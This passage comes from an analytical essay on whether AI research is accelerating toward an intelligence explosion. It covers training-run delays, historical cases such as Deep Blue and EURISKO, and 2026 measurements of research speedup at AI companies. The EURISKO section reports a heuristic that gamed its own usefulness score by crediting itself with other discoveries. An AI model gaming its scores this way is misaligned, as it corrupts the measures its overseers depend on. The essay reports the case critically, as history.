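To go faster than that, the company has to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times for each doubling of the pace of progress. With retraining, progress still accelerates, but efficiency has to double about six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of the run.

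The delay is larger if full automation comes as a surprise and the company has not yet shortened its training runs. Forethought simulated this case with a simple model in which software improves about ten times faster than it did in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the simulated software level reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
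|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining therefore makes an explosion two to three and a half times longer in these examples. That is a big difference for anyone preparing for one, but an explosion that would have taken months still wouldn't take decades. So training time, at least, doesn't refute the premise that each round is quick enough.

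A company can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it further training, better tools or software that runs it more efficiently. A new algorithm for running AI could take effect as soon as engineers installed it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can achieve.

Some research also has to happen in a particular order. Even a company with a million AI workers can't analyse the results of an experiment before the experiment has finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* cites this kind of limit against the usual method of predicting an explosion from historical growth rates. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested the standard growth models mostly against growth of a few per cent a year, so the models may not work for millions of researchers starting at once.

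### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research accelerates, the acceleration might not spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability (skill at improving AI algorithms) from broad capability (usefulness in the wider economy). The feedback loop requires only narrow capability. An AI system could keep getting better at making AI training cheaper without getting much better at running a business or developing a drug.

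This could happen because AI gets quick feedback on algorithms, while biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring breakthroughs in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

The acceleration could be even narrower, affecting only part of training. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI is good at improving only one. Making that process ten times more efficient would make training about 1.8 times more efficient, and even unlimited improvement to it could not make training more than twice as efficient as it was at the start. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

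Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no algorithm can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Since kernels are among the easiest things for AI to improve, early speedups from AI are weak evidence that the gains will continue.

METR tested this with AI agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and better models may get further before stalling. Still, the results fit the idea that AI quickly uses up the easy improvements and then needs help with the rest.

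The main reply is that narrow progress can have broader benefits. An AI system optimizing only for a research benchmark might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either discovery could quickly make AI more useful in fields where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but don't estimate how likely it is.

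## Past predictions that one capability would bring the rest

People have often expected one impressive ability to bring all the others with it. The usual form is "once AI can do X, the singularity is only years away", where X has been chess, self-modification, Go, programming or advanced mathematics. This can mean three different things:

- X is necessary, so an intelligence explosion can't happen until AI can do X. Even if this is true, many other obstacles may remain afterwards, and it is false if AI can get there without X.
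- X is sufficient, so an AI system that can do X will get everything else by itself. This fails if the system still lacks something that X doesn't supply.
- X is a sign that other abilities are close, whether or not it helps to bring them about. It is a bad sign if a machine can do X by a method that works for nothing else.

### Chess

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon described a program that he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to prove mathematical theorems (reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957*, 2020). According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of the program's proofs was more elegant than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's. In the speech, which Simon and Newell published in 1958, they declared that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in "a visible future" these would handle as wide a range of problems as the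 human mind. According to AGIRecord, they also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it.

In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 29 years later than predicted. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

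The missed deadline matters less here than the fact that almost no other capabilities came with the victory. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could do it would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. If unbeatable chess did require general intelligence, any machine that played it would have to be generally intelligent.

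Davis wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in a match. The review explains how wrong Hofstadter's prediction was. Deep Blue could only produce extremely good moves. It could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. But Deep Blue won the next match without being able to do that.

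Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as saying that chess programs reach grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". A person who becomes chess champion probably has a good memory and plans well, so chess skill in people is some evidence of other abilities. Deep Blue's chess skill wasn't evidence of other abilities, because it came from more computation than any person could do.

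Claude Shannon argued in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949, that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Douglas Hofstadter chose to narrow his idea of thinking, and Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his later verdict that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* describes a more alarmist interpretation of Deep Blue's match with Garry Kasparov, in which the machine was the forerunner of a pitiless general intelligence like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

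### EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules

Chess was a weak candidate for a capability that would bring the rest, because a chess program can't improve anything outside the game. Self-modification is a much better candidate. In 1966 Marvin Minsky predicted that once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, a rapid evolutionary process would begin.

Ten years later the computer scientist Douglas Lenat produced AM, a program that explored mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code. For example, it could turn a definition of a set of sets into one of a list of lists by replacing one word. AM rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that it seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no "automated super-mathematicians" appeared. As AM's definitions grew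 from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes to them stopped producing much of interest.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, also looked for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. Its heuristics could operate on other heuristics, including themselves. *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program's greatest success, in a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants built about 20 huge ships, while EURISKO built 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and after the fifth the opponent had none. EURISKO won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules.

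The victories were less general than they sound. EURISKO had found loopholes in the game. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. After the first hit, 100 were left, which was still enough. Lenat had also entered 146 concepts by hand, and he went through the program's output about every 12 hours of computing, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victories.

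EURISKO found ways to speed up some of its own computations. It discovered that a standard test of whether two items had the same contents ran faster if the program first checked whether they were the same object in memory. (This speedup depended on a bug in the programming language and disappeared when the bug was fixed.) EURISKO also found places in its own code where the quicker check was enough. These are small examples of what the fast-algorithm argument describes, but there is no sign that quicker comparisons helped EURISKO find its next improvement.

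EURISKO's attempts to rewrite the code that controlled it "always resulted in bugs". Some of its apparent progress also wasn't real. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible score for usefulness. Lenat eventually worked out that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. He had to add a small block of code that the rest of the program couldn't change.

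### Why EURISKO stalled

Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) calls EURISKO possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI built up to then. He thinks it stalled because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. He compares it with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to itself. If the first pass lets the compiler do 20% more optimisation in the same time, the second brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total never passes 25%. Self-modification therefore adds little if each improvement leads to only a fifth of another.

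The economist Robin Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias the same year, preferred Lenat's own explanation. Lenat had concluded that the design of AI programs mattered less than people thought, and that the programs learned slowly because they knew so little. So he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson pointed out that Lenat's explanation makes a sudden takeoff less plausible, because nobody can acquire a large amount of knowledge through one clever change of design.

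Both men agreed that self-modification had not been enough, but they disagreed about what was missing, and later events contradicted parts of both views. Hanson expected AI systems that could use Cyc to be feasible "well before" ones that could use ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened. Language models got their knowledge from books and web pages, and Cyc never led to general AI. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's view implied a lot of custom engineering for each skill, when in practice more computing power improved many skills at once. But knowledge did matter a great deal, as Lenat had thought, and progress came more from years of bigger training runs than from a single insight.

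If Lenat was right that EURISKO stalled for lack of knowledge, its failure is less reassuring today, because current models are not short of knowledge. Haase's explanation, that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use its discoveries to make more, could still apply to them. AM had one rule that turned lists of the same length into a common form, which Lenat recognised as numbers. The rule couldn't work on its own output, so AM used it only once.

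These explanations may now be testable. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that people found the old files in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death, and that someone got EURISKO running again "with almost no changes".

### Go

Go programs were weak for decades after chess programs became strong, partly because Go has far more possible moves to search. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor AlphaZero then learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself.

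*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* defends the old arguments that AI would leave human ability far behind. It treats AlphaZero as unexpectedly strong confirmation of them, because AI passed centuries of human Go knowledge without having to redesign itself and while still "far from truly general". The essay quotes Yudkowsky as saying that reality had turned out more extreme than his side of the debate with Hanson.

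This is good evidence that AI need not slow down as it approaches the best human performance. It is much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion, because AlphaZero got better at Go without getting any better at designing Go programs. It had a feedback loop, in which a better player produced better games to learn from and so improved further. The loop worked because a computer can play a game of Go very quickly and the rules determine who has won.

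Research on Go proved useful beyond board games when AlphaZero, a program that played Go, was adapted into AlphaTensor, which found new algorithms for multiplying small matrices. But the systems that now write code and prove theorems mostly grew out of language models rather than Go programs.

### Programming

Minsky's prediction is the closest of these to the case of fast algorithms, because AI systems are programs, and a machine that could program well would have an obvious way to improve itself. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and no intelligence explosion had followed.

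One reason is that an AI system can write most of a company's code without saving most of its programmers' time. Suppose the hardest 10% of the code used to take half of their time. A system that writes the other 90% then saves at most half of that time. It may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which raises its share without replacing any human work. And coding is only one part of AI research.

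Yudkowsky's argument with Hanson over office tools raises a similar problem. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky grants that a computer makes some work vastly easier, but he cares only about the part of the gain that goes into making better tools. Hanson asked in the comments whether office workers with modern computers were really only 10% more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that most office work can't be reinvested in this way. Similarly, an AI company can reinvest code that speeds up its experiments, but not code for its billing system.

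AI has written most of the code at these companies for only a short time, though, so a prediction that a singularity would follow within a few years could still be right. The companies' own measurements of research speed are a better test of it than the share of their code that AI writes.

### Research mathematics

In the same 1958 paper, Simon and Newell predicted that computers would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They were wrong by decades, but the automated super-mathematicians whose absence Haase noted in 1987 now exist. In autumn 2026, AI produced important theorems faster than mathematicians could keep up with. Aaronson mentions that Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, already felt like "last week's news" when the next results arrived.

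Lenat's experience is a reason for caution about assuming that one capability will bring others. He assumed that a program that could discover mathematical concepts could discover heuristics in the same way. After six years, he concluded that heuristics were like most other subjects and "it's mathematics that's special". The success of his program AM had depended on a close match between mathematics and the programming language Lisp. A tiny change to a mathematical definition written in Lisp often produced another useful one.

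Mathematics may again be a special case, this time because a computer can check a finished proof. But AM did only mathematics, whereas Anthropic's internal Claude models found a 3-SAT algorithm and also made biologists' software about four times faster. Mathematical ability in 2026 is therefore a much better sign of other abilities than AM's was. Still, it hasn't been shown to be sufficient for anything outside mathematics, and only a few weeks have passed.

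### When one ability is a good sign of others

One capability is strong evidence that others are close only if it is much more likely to appear when they are close than when they are far off. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance of general AI within ten years, and then a machine won at chess. If a win were 1.25 times as likely when general AI was close, the chance should rise only to about 12%. If it were five times as likely, the chance should rise to about 36%. Deep Blue's victory was closer to the first case, because faster chips and better search would eventually have beaten Kasparov whether or not anyone knew how to build general AI.

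| AI can | Necessary for a software intelligence explosion? | Sufficient? | Sign of other abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | No | No | Very weak |
| Change its own heuristics, as EURISKO did | Probably, in some form | No | Weak |
| Beat the best Go players | No | No | Weak |
| Write most of an AI company's code | Probably | Not so far | Fairly strong |
| Do research mathematics | Probably not | Not so far | Fairly strong |

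These are rough judgements, but some are easy to support. In 2022, ChatGPT could write working programs but still made illegal moves in chess, so programming did not require strong chess. Writing code is probably necessary for a software intelligence explosion, which consists largely of changes to software.

The last column gives the defenders' best reply, which is that chess programs were narrow and current models are general, so the old failures may not apply to current models. Scene Wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* quotes an essay that contrasts Deep Blue, which couldn't play checkers, with newer AI systems that can switch between writing poetry and playing chess. These newer systems look rather like the programs Hofstadter imagined in 1979, although narrow programs arrived before them.

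Language models have improved at mathematics, programming, biology and law with each new version, which no earlier program did. The most likely explanation is that something general is improving, so it's reasonable to expect gains on other tasks too. This is a strong reply to anyone who cites Deep Blue as proof that mathematical ability doesn't predict other abilities.

It still doesn't make X sufficient, and a general model can be much better at some things than others. AI companies have good reason to train their models heavily on mathematics and code, because a computer can grade the answers, so models may become much better at both than at other tasks. The most informative evidence would be steady improvement on tasks that are hard to grade and that nobody trained the model for, especially choosing which experiments are worth running. If models improved at mathematics but not at those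 tasks, the chess comparison would start to look fair.

### The trouble with a list of failures

Chess and EURISKO are famous partly because they were disappointing, so a list of such cases can't show how often these predictions fail. The list is also biased because no intelligence explosion has happened yet. Every past prediction that one would quickly follow some achievement has therefore failed, and that would be true even if the next achievement were about to trigger one.

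In the case of Fermi's reactor, the example from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, someone who had only watched the neutron level during the early pulls of the rod would have expected it to settle after the next pull too. Fermi could predict when it wouldn't, because he understood the physics and had calculated that the reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Nobody can do that calculation for AI, so although the failures show that chess, Go and EURISKO's kind of self-modification were below the threshold, they give little idea of how far below.

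The history of technology also has plenty of cases where a single capability did unlock many others. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sums up Hanson's picture of progress as a series of jumping-off points, such as gears leading to the steam engine and then the railway. These steps took decades, though. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic* says that each new thing people learn to change deliberately makes everything else easier to improve, yet lasting changes in the rate of growth have been very rare.

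Text prediction is the best example within AI of one capability bringing others. GPT-2, from 2019, learned only to predict the next piece of text, but it could also produce crude translations and summaries. Larger models trained in the same way learned to answer questions and write programs. This worked because text covers nearly every subject, so predicting it requires many abilities. Predicting the next word of a French translation requires some French, and predicting the last line of a calculation requires some arithmetic. Hofstadter's mistake was to think that chess was such a task, one that a machine could master only by learning a great deal else.

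One capability can bring many others, as happened quite recently. Getting from GPT-2 to AI that writes most of the code at leading companies took about seven years, far more chips, better data and a lot of additional training. People supplied nearly all of the chips, data and training, at least at first. An intelligence explosion would need AI to supply them instead.

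## Measurements of AI research speeding up inside companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Some of Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but the best outside estimate is that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

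All these figures could be right, because they measure different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can differ from the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Lines of code that AI wrote | Easy or unnecessary lines count as much as important ones |
| Task success | Delegated tasks that AI finishes | Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and have to check the results |
| Staff uplift | How much more each researcher gets done | Research also needs chips for experiments |
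| Pace of progress | How quickly the models improve | Other causes, such as more chips, can also change it |

### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much extra research this represents, and noted that some colleagues disagree with the conclusion (Kwa 2026). The simplest version of the estimate assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is proportional to the square root of the code they produce times the square root of everything else they do. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

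Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Time now spent coding | Staff uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding. Total code could then have risen eightfold only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same rise.

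Kwa's central estimate is a bit lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are serious. The uplift could be lower still if AI writes more lines than necessary. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Some of the extra code may also be of little use, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. But the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding, which is probably too pessimistic.

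Research also depends on computing power, so if that doesn't grow too, research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. By this formula, staff who are 2.5 times as productive make research about 1.7 times faster, and doubling its speed requires staff to be about 3.5 times as productive. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress.

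Staff give higher estimates of their own uplift, with a median of fourfold in a March 2026 Anthropic survey. But such estimates can be badly wrong. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, but the result is a good reason to distrust surveys. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

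### The tasks that OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI published two sets of measurements in autumn 2026. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), mostly describes how much the company's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

An agent can spend eight hours on something useless, so its workday is not equivalent to a person's. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but its supply of chips had grown too, so AI may not account for the whole increase. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

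More persuasive evidence came from the company's help desks. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell. These declines suggest that agents had removed a delay, although nobody knows how much that sped up research as a whole.

The second set of measurements, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often AI agents succeed without help. In October they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models.

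Doubling an agent's success rate does not double a researcher's output, because the researcher still has to check each attempt and do the task by hand when the attempt fails. If a task takes a person three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, a failed attempt brings the researcher's total to three and a half hours.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speedup |
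|---|---|---|
| No agent | 3 hours | None |
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

If checking took an hour, an agent with a 23% success rate would waste the researcher's time, and one with a 46% success rate would make the researcher only about 15% faster. Small improvements in reliability can therefore matter a great deal once agents are good enough to be worth using, and can make AI's contribution seem to appear suddenly after years of steady improvement in the models.

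OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks suit them, while the figures would understate the improvement if researchers began assigning more ambitious tasks. The September study also relied on AI to classify the results. It found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

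### Longer tasks, and tasks without an answer key

METR's time horizons avoid the selection problem because METR chooses the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve predicting an AI system's chance of success from the length of the task, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At this rate they grow about tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks.

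This is extremely fast, but a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth. Progress would be accelerating only if the doubling time were getting shorter. Tadepalli estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for the period since 2023, which would make the new rate about 1.2 times faster. The two estimates use different tasks and cover different periods, so even that small difference may not be real.

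Long time horizons are also hard to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR has since added longer tasks, but skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

The bigger problem is that a computer can check the answers to these tasks. Models did much worse when METR tried tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

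Designing a good test of AI ability is part of AI research, and probably resembles choosing a promising experiment more than most programming tasks do. So this failure is evidence of a weak link that time horizons do not detect. But METR found that models were improving at hard-to-score tasks too, which makes the failure less worrying for believers in a near-term singularity.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

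The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, chips, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a clear test of success, and much valuable work has neither. AP (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly".

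The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates.

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
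| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who follows only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

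Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year since then. The rate for models without this ability was 6 points a year. People invented reasoning models, and the difference between the two rates is larger than the acceleration METR found. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration, on three of the four measures it examined, to reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins six months before these models appeared, so it may include some unusually slow progress.

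METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the new acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's extra help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The public cannot check this attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the details, outsiders can't tell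 whether METR considered the right bottlenecks.

There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Claude. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result probably wasn't wishful thinking. Still, METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

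The assessment also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life". The pace at Anthropic may therefore have doubled while people were still doing the most important work.

### How much more productive the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reasons step by step that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by considerably more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

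1. A model's capability depends on both software and training computation. Suppose each used to contribute half of the yearly progress. If computation keeps growing as before, software has to contribute three times as much as it did for total progress to double.
2. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
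3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine for the second step and a roughly tenfold uplift needed by November 2026. The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this is weak support because people have been very wrong about their own productivity.

Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.5. If both estimates are right, uplift roughly quadrupled in about half a year, but one of them may be wrong. Greenblatt's formula implies that an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double the pace of research. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from assumptions about chips. METR probably saw relevant evidence, but Anthropic redacted it.

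### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. The company can therefore meet the threshold before the pace has doubled.

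In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

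The public statement was literally true, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Because the announcement is not a measurement of a doubled pace, it adds little to METR's evidence. It does show that people with access to the redacted data expect the acceleration to continue. Based on METR's findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold on observed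 results alone.

### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speedup in its AI progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

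A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may both be true. Steady progress usually takes more and more research effort, because ideas get harder to find. If AI supplied that extra effort, it could be a major factor in Google's gains while the pace stayed the same. The laboratory might also have released models more often without improving them faster over the year. Something may also have changed between the October report and the interview, since Google DeepMind released several models that autumn. An executive's remark to a journalist is weaker evidence than an internal index, but an index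 of test scores can miss improvements.

Google's experience is evidence against a simple link between how much of a company's code AI writes and how much its research speeds up. AI writes most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, but only Anthropic shows strong signs of having doubled its pace. Either Anthropic gets more out of AI in research tasks other than coding, or the two companies measure progress too differently for a fair comparison.

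### The 15% threshold

None of these measurements shows directly whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated this in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep it going without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and asked how much one extra point raises the productivity of AI research.

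They calculate that AI outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out, based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity gains.

The public frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Over 14 points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to a 3.3-fold increase in productivity, while a gain of 15% per point compounds to a 7.1-fold increase. With no extra chips or staff, a 3.3-fold increase would not be enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

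By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. It would have to be about 1.7 times stronger, whereas Naam estimated five to ten times. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the return has been increasing, and an average since the launch of coding agents would hide a recent rise. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

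The 9% figure depends heavily on how accurate the engineers' uplift estimates are. Suppose, for illustration, that the index rose 16 points while staff uplift went from nothing to fourfold, a return of about 9% per point. If the true uplift were only twofold, the return would be about 4%, and if it were tenfold, as Cotra estimates for November, slightly more than 15%. Published uplift estimates therefore vary enough to put the loop well below the threshold or just above it.

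The 15% figure is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much software improvements reduce the computation needed. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest gaps in the data are on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided among inputs, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw some evidence on algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish it.

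### What can follow a doubled pace

The pace of Anthropic's progress could double and then fall again, because in the growth models a one-time increase in productivity isn't enough to sustain a faster pace. Before AI helped much, research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Suppose this was just enough to keep software progress steady as ideas got harder to find. At twice the pace, researchers use up easy ideas twice as fast, so research effort has to grow 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8-fold, a year. If staff keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, AI must also raise each researcher's productivity 2.4-fold every year.

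| Pace to maintain | Growth needed in AI uplift each year |
|---|---|
| The old pace | None |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 times | 5.8 times |
| 4 times | 14 times |

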